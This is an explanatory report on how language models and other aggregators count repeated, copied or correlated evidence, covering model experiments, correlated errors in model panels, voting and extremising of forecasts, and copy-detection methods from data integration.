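| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source, but its choices did not change when the records changed, whereas GPT-6 Sol changed every choice. The recognition figures concern reliability, so they do not show whether each model identified which reports were independent. The last column shows only how much independence affected the models' choices, from almost nothing to 70 percentage points.

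A model that responds little to source independence in one setting can still respond to it in another. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points in a simpler comparison, where two speakers gave the same report and the researchers changed only whether both relied on one observation or each had their own. In the main test, the model may have based its choices on the sources' track records, so independence had little effect.

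The simpler comparison also produced one of the clearest cases of a model discounting repetition. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation shifted them by 5.7 points. When the second speaker had a separate observation, the shift was 58.7 points. The prompt included the source of each report, whereas the reprint experiment included it only when the researchers added a note.

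These conflicts had no single correct answer, so a model that moved by 70 points might have been right or might have overreacted.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model's correct judgement may not affect its answer. They asked 12 models to check proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems with those proposals shown to them. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid proposals that they had correctly rejected when checking.

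The researchers could read the result of the check from the internal activity of one of the models, a Llama model. Changing that signal had almost no effect on the model's final answer, whereas the corresponding change in a Gemma model did affect the answer. The experiment concerned wrong answers rather than shared origins, but it shows how a problem can be detectable in a model's internal activity without influencing its answer.

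Asking a model what influenced it may not reveal that it gives repeated evidence too much weight. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among the roughly nine documents.

### When the prompt gives the dependence in numbers

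Measuring double counting exactly requires problems where the correct weight for each report is known. Shao and colleagues used the yes-or-no model described earlier, in which two sources each produce three reports and every report is right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how the sources produced the reports, which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on one another. Four models answered 2,976 such problems without instructions on how to count the reports.

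Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Both models correctly gave three agreeing reports from one source less weight as the reports became more dependent. In another test, when the prompt identified the original report, they treated a paraphrase of it almost the same as a copy. They also gave a new report from the same source the correct additional weight.

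Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. The table shows the weight it gave three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as an equivalent number of independent reports.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Haiku's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Part of this error arose because Haiku gave too much weight to agreement in general, even when the three reports were fully independent. But in the last row, where the reports were perfect copies of their source, Haiku still gave them nearly the weight that three independent reports should get. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, that weight would produce about 86% confidence when the correct confidence was 65%.

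GPT-6 Luna erred in the opposite direction. Its most common answer was the starting probability given in the prompt, with no adjustment for the reports. At the two middle levels of dependence, it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single independent report deserves. A warning about double counting would be poorly suited to this error. Shao and colleagues found that telling models to count each source once had very different effects on different models.

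Two open-weight models made larger errors than Haiku when the reports were perfect copies. Qwen2.5-32B gave three copies the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. Even an aggregator that ignored the shared source entirely would count them as only three.

### Why the results differ

A model that reads three similar articles has to infer that they share an origin, decide that this matters, and work out how much weight they deserve. The experiments left different amounts of this task to the models. Naphade left all of it. Krishna and colleagues supplied information about the studies but, in the ordinary aggregation task, no rule for using it. Shao and colleagues supplied both the origins and the numbers, so their models mainly had to calculate.

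Stating that sources share an origin helps with some models but not others. Metales and colleagues added a note to the three reprints saying that they all came from one wire story. Acceptance fell to zero for Gemini Pro and to 79% for Gemini Flash, but it did not change significantly for Llama (74%) or phi4 (82%).

Gemini Pro overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it should have accepted about 64% after three copies of one report. Gemini Flash also overcorrected when given ten reprints and the note, accepting 20% of the claims compared with 93% after one report. Neither model had any knowledge of the invented people, so neither could reject only the false claims.

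Here too, the answer options exaggerated the effect. When Gemini Pro could answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims after a single report and for every claim with the note, so the note made it only slightly more cautious. The fall from 64% to zero occurred largely because, without that option, it answered "false" when it was unsure.

Smaller overcorrections can affect evidence that nobody copied. Shao and colleagues report that in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao, Li and colleagues found that statements about sources could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, or about one to three percentage points when starting from even odds.

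The task is easier when dependence is given in numbers rather than words. Shao and colleagues gave the same four models 998 of the problems again, with verbal levels of dependence instead of figures. Opus came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the figures. Some loss was inevitable because the exact answer can't be recovered from a verbal description. Both models still adjusted for dependence in the right direction. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of the correct 1.70, a much smaller error than Haiku made even with the figures.

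Differences between models may partly reflect how much they could reason before answering. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. Haiku could still write out some working. When the researchers told it to give only the answer, its average output fell from 189 tokens (pieces of text) to 15, and the number of near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs happened at different times, so the instruction may not explain the whole change. The open-weight models also had to answer without showing any reasoning, so their results can't be fairly compared with those of Opus and Sol to judge ability.

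However, reasoning does not always help. In Naphade's experiment, asking models to reason step by step changed their average probabilities by less than one percentage point. Calculation helps when the prompt contains the necessary figures, but contested web documents contain no figure for how much they overlap.

Kawada and Kellis found that a proposed answer was more persuasive if the model already leaned towards it. They also found that the combined effect of repeated evidence was smaller than the sum of its separate effects. The same reprint might therefore sway a model already inclined to believe the claim and hardly affect another, even if both had the same tendency to double count.

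The best results came from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose calculations were nearly perfect when sources were labelled and error rates were known. Ordinary searches seldom provide those conditions. The strongest evidence of overcounting comes from older or smaller models that read prose. None of these experiments tested whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would notice copying in ordinary articles that do not mark their shared origins.

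## Do several models or agents amount to several opinions?

A group of models or agents usually provides fewer independent opinions than it has members, because the members tend to make the same mistakes. How many fewer depends on whether they read different material, run on different models, or differ only in the random choices a model makes as it writes.

Suppose an investor wants to know whether a factory will close. They could give one set of documents to the same model ten times, give them to ten different models, or send ten agents to find different documents.

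| Arrangement | Errors that can average away | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers many times from the same material | Random variation between answers | The model's consistent mistakes and any faults in the material |
| Different models answer from the same material | Random variation and the quirks of each model | Mistakes the models have in common and any faults in the material |
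| Agents on one model read different material | Random variation and faults peculiar to one document | The model's consistent mistakes and faults common to the documents |

If ten models read the same documents, and one contains a false statement from an official, all ten models may repeat it. Agents that read other documents might find evidence against it.

### One model, many answers

Averaging a model's repeated answers removes only the random part of its error, which can be small. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can state exactly. Fifteen open-weight models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

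Each error consists of the model's average error on that question, which affects all its answers, and a remainder that varies from one answer to the next. For a typical model, the first part accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

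Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.906 count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent answers under the formula for the effective number of reports.

The answers to any single question were nearly independent, in that one unusually high answer did not make the next more likely to be high. But they clustered around the wrong value, and an aggregator cannot measure how far that value is from the truth. The jurors who all saw the same trial had a similar problem.

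Debate did not help much either. Three rounds shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the error those answers shared. Anyone who took the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much too confident.

When questions have distinct answers, a team can vote instead of averaging. With enough runs of one model, the answer the model gives most often wins the vote. Suppose the right answer appears in 40% of runs, and the other 60% scatter over dozens of wrong answers. The right answer will almost always win a large vote, even though most runs are wrong. But if 45% of runs give the same wrong answer, adding runs makes that answer more likely to win.

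Voting helps when the right answer recurs across runs and the wrong answers vary. In their study of agent teams, Fortuna and Bertalanič prompted 13 models to answer before explaining their reasoning, and found that voting helped little. On school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of 30 runs was right 54.4% of the time, but voting achieved almost none of that potential gain.

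Voting can work better on harder mathematics. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had a model attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each and reports that its wrong answers took many different values. A weighted vote solved an average of 39.3 problems. Telling the model to work backwards or start with small cases in some attempts gave scores between 38 and 40, so varying the instructions made no clear difference. Using a smaller model lowered the average to 31.

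The best score from voting was 42, but a separate analysis found that 20 attempts would include a right answer to about 45.5 of the problems. On some problems, a wrong answer had evidently received more votes than the right one. A program that could check each proposed answer might identify some of the right answers that voting missed.

### Different models, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

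Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore make a panel more accurate but less varied.

These figures cover only cases where two models are both wrong, and don't measure how often that happens. Some wrong options may tempt people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, faults in the key will make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

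Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Developers often use panels of judges to reduce this kind of bias.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, meaning seven developers' lines of models. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

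9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6.

The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9%. If they had been independent and equally accurate, that rate would have been a small fraction of 1%. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A user would need questions with known answers to find out which judge was best.

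Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" judge may only have sided with a minority of people. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three tests. Kohli drew the answers for that estimate at random from the pooled responses, so it could not detect mistakes that the same people tended to make together.

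Choosing judges from different families hardly reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.603, was one judge from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.456.

On the Fermi questions, answers from different models were less correlated than answers from one model (0.591 compared with 0.906). By the same formula, 30 answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.10 for 30 answers from one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. However, no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

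In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without access to documents or the internet. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

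Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the best models. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and nearly ten points above the overall average of about 75%. Correlated errors were not the only reason it fell short of the best model, since it also gave equal weight to every model, including one that was right only 57.7% of the time. But they still lowered its accuracy substantially, because 15 independent voters of average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

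### Agents that read different material

Bara's company-memo experiment compared repeated readings of one memo with readings of separate memos. The companies' true quarterly revenue averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 100. Each memo implied a total that was typically 50 away from the truth. The model had to work out that total from one division's revenue, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth since the previous quarter. The model could not guess the revenue from a company's name, so any useful information had to come from the memo.

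One formula combined the model's reports as if they were independent, and another allowed for reports that came from the same memo. Both accounted for what companies typically earned. The table shows the results for the first formula. The last column is calculated from that formula's stated uncertainty and Bara's ratios of actual to stated error.

| Reports | Coverage of the 95% interval | Typical error of the final estimate |
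|---|---|---|
| 1 reading of one memo | 94.0% | 63 |
| 16 readings of one memo | 40.0% | 83 |
| 32 readings of one memo | 26.3% | 84 |
| 16 readings, each of a separate memo | 92.7% | 23 |

Adding readings of the same memo made the final estimate less accurate as well as overconfident. With one reading, the formula gave 56% of the weight to the reading and the rest to the revenue of a typical company. With 32, it gave the readings 98% of the weight, as if they had come from 32 different memos. A formula that allowed for both the shared memo and the model's repeated mistakes had a typical error of about 59 with 32 readings.

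Accounting for the shared memo raised coverage from 40.0% to 86.0% when all 16 readings were of one memo, but made no difference when there were 16 separate memos.

Bara estimated the correlation of 0.719 between reading errors by comparing repeated readings of the same memo. If the errors had been independent, the variance among these readings would have matched the total variance of the reading errors, but it was only 28% of that total. The other 72% came from mistakes that recurred in every reading of a memo. These recurring mistakes had a typical size of 61, larger than the memo's own error of 50. The part that changed between readings had a typical size of 38, and only this part would average out over repeated readings.

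The figure partly reflects the small model's unreliable arithmetic. A model that did every sum correctly would produce the same total each time, so the effective number of reports would fall to one even though each report was more accurate. A low effective number therefore means that extra reports are redundant, not that the answer is poor.

Agents that run on one model can collect different evidence if they search separately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that runs five times on each question. In one example, all five runs started with an estimate of 50%, but the estimates diverged because the runs' searches found different evidence. An aggregator can gain more from these runs than from five readings of one document, unless the searches lead back to the same source.

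### Weighting the votes

A voting rule can give less weight to models that tend to err together. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. Together they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. Five were versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, so an ordinary vote gave that family far more influence than the others.

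Bugaud's first remedy was to have each family agree on an answer, then have the families vote, with more weight given to accurate ones. On one test, this raised accuracy from zero to 26% on questions where the best model was right but the majority was wrong, but those were only 2.5% of all questions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a much larger group of questions, where the best model and the majority had both been right, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

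A milder discount for large families, combined with extra weight for accurate ones, raised scores on all three tests by 0.17 to 0.31 points. A trained program that scored each proposed answer partly by how many models and families supported it gained more, 0.61 to 2.45 points. Bugaud also found that reducing a large family's influence can lower scores. One version lost 0.6 points on questions about text in images, where the Qwen2.5-VL family was especially strong.

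Kohli had less success with judges. Weighting them by accuracy or by estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weighting them by the correlations between their errors closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another. These correlation-based weights use *second-order information*, or how voters' answers relate to one another. Estimating it from errors takes many questions with known answers, and the estimates may not hold for new kinds of questions.

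Small combinations can still be valuable. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping or separate comparison groups. They paired forecasters that were each weaker than the best in their group and learned the weights from earlier questions. In 11 groups, at least one such pair matched or beat the best forecaster. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so some may have succeeded by luck. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

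### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

Averaging can also make a group of forecasters too cautious. If two people each give the factory a 70% chance of closing, their average is 70%. But if they started from even odds and relied on independent evidence, their combined estimate should be 84.5%, the same as for two independent newspaper reports.

*Extremising* corrects for this by moving the average further from 50%. A common version multiplies the average log odds by a number d:

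log odds of the combined forecast = d × average log odds

Extremising with d = 2 turns 70% into 84.5%, as if two independent reports had agreed. If the second forecaster had copied the first, d should be 1. For forecasters who agree and started from even odds, d is therefore the number of independent reports their agreement counts as. Peng and colleagues describe work by Satopää and others that relates the right amount of extremising to how much the forecasters' information differs.

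Baron and others give a second justification for extremising, that forecasters may state probabilities too close to 50%. In that case, extremising would improve even a single person's forecasts. Better results after extremising therefore do not by themselves show that the forecasters had independent evidence.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a forecasting agent ten times on each question and averages the results. On one set of questions, averaging lowered the Brier score (the average squared error) from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Extremising the averaged forecasts, or moving them further from 50%, by multiplying their log odds by √3 then lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

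The multiplier turns 70% into 81%, whether the ten runs found ten separate sources or read the same article. *AIA Forecaster* presents it mainly as a correction for forecasts that stay too close to 50%. Applying the same multiplier to single runs would help test that explanation. If their forecasts improved just as much, little of the benefit would come from combining different information.

Murphy's forecasting system did not clearly need such a correction. Murphy tried a rule that could pull the combined forecast towards 50%, but the best setting left the forecast unchanged. A more general adjustment, which can push forecasts in either direction, did not clearly improve the main model's forecasts overall. The right multiplier evidently depends on the model and the questions, so √3 may not suit another system.

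Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the forecasters share information. Suppose two forecasters know that 10% of similar factories close each year, and each has independent evidence that raises the probability to 30%. Starting from 10% and counting both pieces of evidence gives about 62%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 30%, and extremising that average by doubling its log odds gives about 16%. Extremising lowers the estimate because 30% is below 50%, even though both forecasters found evidence that closure was more likely than usual.

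Asa Palley and Jack Soll addressed this problem for human groups in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Their method asks each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average of the others' estimates. The prediction helps separate what everyone knows from what each person knows privately.

Suppose 100 people estimate how many workers a factory has. All have read an article that puts the number at 200, and each has also made an equally reliable observation of their own. Those observations average 300. If each person gives equal weight to the article and their own observation, the estimates average 250. The article then gets half the weight, although it is only one of 101 pieces of evidence.

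A person who estimates 250 will expect other people's observations to average about 250. Those people have also read the article, so this person will predict that their estimates average 225. The group's average estimate is therefore 25 higher than its average prediction, which shows that the article lowered the estimates. Because each person's own observation had half the weight, the correction is twice the gap, or 50, and the final answer is 300.

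An aggregator could ask a panel of models the same two questions. The method would help only if the models had different private information and could predict each other's answers reasonably well. Ten runs of one model on the same documents would have no private information to separate out.

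## Can a system tell copying from corroboration by reading the reports?

A system that sees only two agreeing reports on one question cannot tell whether one is a copy. It has a better chance if it can compare the two sources' statements on many questions, because sources that keep making the same unusual mistakes have probably copied. Detecting copying matters for most of the weighting methods described so far, since an aggregator can't discount a shared origin unless it has some sign of one.

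### Why two reports are not enough

Bara proves this with a claim that is as likely to be true as false. One report supports it and is right with probability p. A second report, just as reliable, agrees. If the second is a copy, the probability that the claim is true stays at p. If the second is conditionally independent, the probability rises to

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For reports that are right 70% of the time, the correct answers are 70% and 84.5%, as in the newspaper example.

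A rule that uses only the reports receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The correct answers are 14.5 points apart, so no answer can be within 7.2 points of both. An answer of 77.2% is equally far from each, and any other answer is further off in one case. Choosing an answer at random doesn't help, because the average error in one of the two cases would still be at least as large. Knowing how reliable the reports are doesn't help either, since the theorem already allows the rule to depend on that reliability, p.

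With two reports, the unavoidable error is at most about 7.5 percentage points, but it grows with the number of reports. Ten agreeing reports justify 70% confidence if they are all copies of one and 99.98% if they are independent, so any single answer must be off by at least about 15 points in one of the two cases.

An aggregator can do better on average if it knows how common copying is. Suppose half of all second reports are copies. Copies always agree with the original, whereas two independent reports agree 58% of the time (both are right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%). Agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 63%, and the best estimate of the probability that the claim is true is 75.3%. This estimate is well calibrated over many such pairs, but it is 5 points too high for every copied pair and 9 points too low for every independent one. Bara accepts that similarity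 between reports can be evidence of a common origin in this statistical sense, but similarity cannot settle every case.

### A test that varied wording and origin separately

Bara also tested software that tries to recognise common origins from wording. The software converts each report's written explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups reports with similar embeddings and treats each group as one source.

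The test used the same kind of company memos as Bara's experiment on report counts. In each of 200 fictional cases, a language model produced four reports, either all from one memo or each from a different memo. A simple program then replaced the explanations with stock text, worded either alike or differently, and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

Switching from similar to different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Switching from one memo to four should have raised it by 3, but raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

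| Reports | Correct grouping | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four memos, similar wording | All separate | Merged 62.2% of pairs |
| One memo, different wording | All together | Separated 84.6% of pairs |

These rates depend on how similar two explanations must be before the software groups them. Bara tried every threshold that could change the result, and none brought the worse of the two error rates below 84.6%. The mistakes also affected the final estimates. For reports from one memo, rewording alone reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals by 12.5 percentage points.

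The design partly guaranteed this result. The program that supplied the stock text never read the reports, so the text contained no trace of the memo behind it. Software that compared only the text therefore couldn't detect the common source. In ordinary reports, an odd phrase or an unusual figure might reveal a common origin. Bara describes the experiment as a deliberately artificial stress test of one method on one kind of document. It can't show how often wording misleads such software in practice.

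### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

The best evidence that a system can detect copying comes from data integration, the field that combines databases with conflicting entries. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a method that compares two sources across all the questions both answer. It relies on a question usually having one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Independent sources therefore often give the same right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

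Suppose two online bookshops list authors for the same books. For such a case, the researchers assume that an independent entry is wrong 20% of the time, that each book has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a shop that copies takes 80% of its entries from the other.

If the shops are independent, both are wrong about a book 4% of the time, but they make the same mistake only 0.04% of the time. If one copies the other, they share a mistake about 16% of the time, or about 400 times as often. Copying makes a shared correct entry only 1.2 times as likely, raising the rate from 64% to 76.8%. The shops are one-fifth as likely to differ on an entry if one copies the other.

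These likelihood ratios multiply the starting odds, which the researchers set at 1 to 4 in favour of copying. The table applies them to four pairs of shops. Each pair lists 20 books in common and agrees on 15.

| Shared correct entries | Shared mistakes | Different entries | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| 13 | 2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | over 99.99% |

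A program that measured only how often the shops agree would treat all four pairs alike.

The result depends heavily on there being many possible wrong answers. If each question had only one, as yes-or-no questions do, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400. The probability of copying for the pair in the last row would then be 5%.

### Finding the mistakes and the copier

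The method depends on identifying wrong entries, but copying can make a wrong entry look like the majority view. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which entries are true and estimating which sources copy, until the estimates stop changing.

Their example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied the third, with a few changes, so a plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. In the first round, the method gave the first two sources an 87% probability of copying because they agreed on three employers. It also rated the other three sources as likely copiers and reduced their combined weight, which changed which entries it treated as true. The first two sources now shared only correct entries, so their probability of copying fell to 18%. The other three still shared mistakes,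 and their probabilities stayed at 97% or more. The revised vote got four employers right. An extended version that also estimated each source's accuracy got all five.

A suspected copier keeps some of its vote, because it may have found or checked an entry itself. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. The three sources then count as 2.08 votes. This total resembles an effective number of reports but is calculated differently.

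The method infers who copied whom by comparing the accuracy of the shared entries with each source's overall accuracy. Suppose one bookshop is right about 60% of its books and another about 95%, and they give identical entries for ten books, six correct and four wrong. That is a normal result for the less accurate shop but a very poor one for the other, so the more accurate shop probably copied these entries. Under the same settings as before, this pattern is about 400 times more likely if the more accurate shop was the copier. If the two shops were equally accurate, the pattern would not indicate which one copied.

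The researchers tested the method on 877 real bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote gave the right authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and the full method, which also considered accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89%. It also identified 508 pairs of shops as probable copiers, but the researchers had nothing comparable to the book covers to confirm the copying.

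### From one question to many

Bara's theorem is compatible with this success because it applies to an aggregator that sees only one question. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on any one question 58% of the time, so a single agreement is weak evidence of copying. They agree on ten questions in a row only 0.4% of the time, whereas a source that copies everything always agrees with the source it copies. If the probability of copying was 50% beforehand, ten agreements would raise it to 99.6%.

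Agreement alone is enough to suggest copying here only because the sources are so often wrong. If each were right 99% of the time, independent sources would agree on all ten questions 82% of the time. The same ten agreements would then raise the probability of copying from 50% to 55%. Accurate sources agree because they are right, so shared mistakes are a better sign of copying.

Even a convincing track record doesn't establish whether a source copied on a particular occasion. Suppose an aggregator has learned that one newspaper copies 80% of its stories from another and researches the rest independently, and that both are right 70% of the time. When the two agree that a factory will close, the probability of closure is 71.8%. The aggregator can give the second report the weight it deserves on average, even though it can't determine whether the newspaper copied this story.

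Many aggregators have no such record. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops had at least ten books in common. An AI agent that fetches five pages about one factory may have no other statements from those sites to compare. Checking for copying is also slow, because a program has to compare sources in pairs. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make the search for true values 10 to 100 times slower.

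### When shared mistakes mislead

Copy detection can make results worse if it misidentifies mistakes. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues tested copy detection on websites that publish flight times and stock data.

| Method | Flights: correct values | Stocks: correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Vote with copy detection | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| Same method, given the sites' accuracy and known copying | 96.0% | 95.8% |

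On flights, copy detection corrected more than half of the errors that a plain vote made. On stocks, it treated figures very close to the truth as wrong, so two sites that gave nearly the right figure seemed to share a mistake. The method therefore flagged possible copying between many pairs of sites. The last row shows that allowing for copying also helps with stocks if the information about copying is accurate.

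Common mistakes cause a similar problem. If a company moved its head office last month, many directories will still list the old address without having copied one another. Dong and colleagues therefore propose treating a common mistake as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

Shared mistakes can also come from a common way of reading. The multiple-choice tests described earlier showed that language models often give the same wrong answer without seeing each other's answers. If two agents running on the same model misread the same kind of table in separate documents, a copy detector might flag one report as a copy of the other. An aggregator would be right to discount their agreement, but if it treated the agents as having read a single document, it would look for more documents instead of the different reader it needed.

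*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues) describes websites that copy from the same third site, or from a site that is itself a copier. Two such sites can share many mistakes even if neither has used the other. Whether the copying was direct may not matter much for an aggregator that only needs to discount their agreement, but it matters more to someone who wants to find the origin and check it.

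### Matching the wording

Near-duplicate matching looks for copied text in the reports themselves, so it needs no track record. Metales and colleagues used it to estimate how often news outlets carry the same story. Their software breaks the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It links two articles if at least 60% of all the runs in the pair appear in both.

The researchers classified 150 linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant and checked a sample themselves. In 123 pairs the articles were related, most often because they carried the same agency story or belonged to the same media group. All 27 false matches came from standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers removed lines that appeared in at least 20 articles before matching, the share of correct matches rose from 82% to 97%, but the software missed seven real matches.

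The software also found 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened and stripped of their agency credit. But the more reprints a story has, the more likely the software is to miss at least one. If it misses each one independently, the chance of missing at least one of ten reprints is 57%, and a single missed reprint looks like a second source. Deliberate rewording can defeat similarity filters altogether.

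Two reporters who independently cover the same event should write about the same things, so comparing meaning instead of wording has the weakness that Bara's theorem predicts. Metales and colleagues used several embedding models to compare original articles with rewrites and with independent reports of the same event. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports.

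The researchers also tried counting new details. Their test flags a report as a copy if more than 60% of its names, dates, figures and quotations appear in an earlier report. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports, but it caught only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had written from the same source as another article. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own. Some of these additions may be new evidence, as when a reporter phones a factory's suppliers, so some misses matter less than others. The test also doesn't account for what a report asserts, so it finds the same details in "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied".

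For these journalists' articles, simple word matching worked better than counting new details, because some articles kept long passages from the source. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, word matching scored the same-source pair higher 90% of the time, compared with about 61% for counting new details and 50% for guessing.

A match shows that two texts are related, but not how. If two newspapers summarise the same press release and a third copies one of the summaries, the software may put all three in one group, but it cannot reconstruct which text came from which.

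### Dates and citations

Dates can help show which report could have copied the other. A burst of similar articles within hours of the first suggests copying, though the reporters may all have attended the same press conference. If a website repeatedly adopts another site's changes soon after they appear, that is stronger evidence of copying than any one pair of dates.

Dates may not show a reader which report is the original. In the uranium case, reports based on the forgery reached the CIA before the forged documents did. The earliest version a search finds may also be a reprint. In the groups of matching articles that Metales and colleagues found, the earliest was often on the site of a newspaper that carried a news agency's story, not on the agency's own site.

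Citations can reveal that reports share a source, but missing citations are weak evidence that reports are independent. Metales and colleagues compared 167 pairs of differently worded articles that seemed to cover the same event. Only nine pairs (5%) credited the same agency or press release. When the researchers read 40 of the pairs, they found seven (18%) that came from the same source, so most pairs with a shared source probably did not both credit it. Websites can reveal links in other ways. The flight sites that shared data sometimes displayed a partner's logo, embedded its search form or sent users' queries to it.

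Two reports that cite the same source are not necessarily equivalent, since one of the writers may have gathered more evidence. Reports that cite different sources can also depend on the same origin. If one newspaper cites Reuters and another cites the Associated Press, their reports look separate, but both agencies may have quoted the same official. A reader can discover this only by tracing each citation back to its origin, which requires a record of every step.

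## Which independence checks should an AI aggregator run?

An aggregator should establish where its reports came from before it decides how much weight to give their agreement. The checks work best in this order, because most of them use the results of earlier ones:

1. Trace each claim to its origin.
2. Group the reports by origin, not by web address.
3. Mark each report's lineage as known or unknown.
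4. Estimate how far the separate origins could share an error.
5. State confidence as a range between full dependence and independence.
6. Remove one origin at a time and see how the answer changes.

Suppose an aggregator starts with a 50% probability that a factory will close, then reads six reports that it will. Any one of these reports alone would raise the odds of closure to 3 to 1, or 75%.

| Report | Where the claim came from |
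|---|---|
| News agency story | An electricity company official: the factory's power use has halved |
| Newspaper article | Rewrite of the agency story |
| News website article | Rewrite of the newspaper article |
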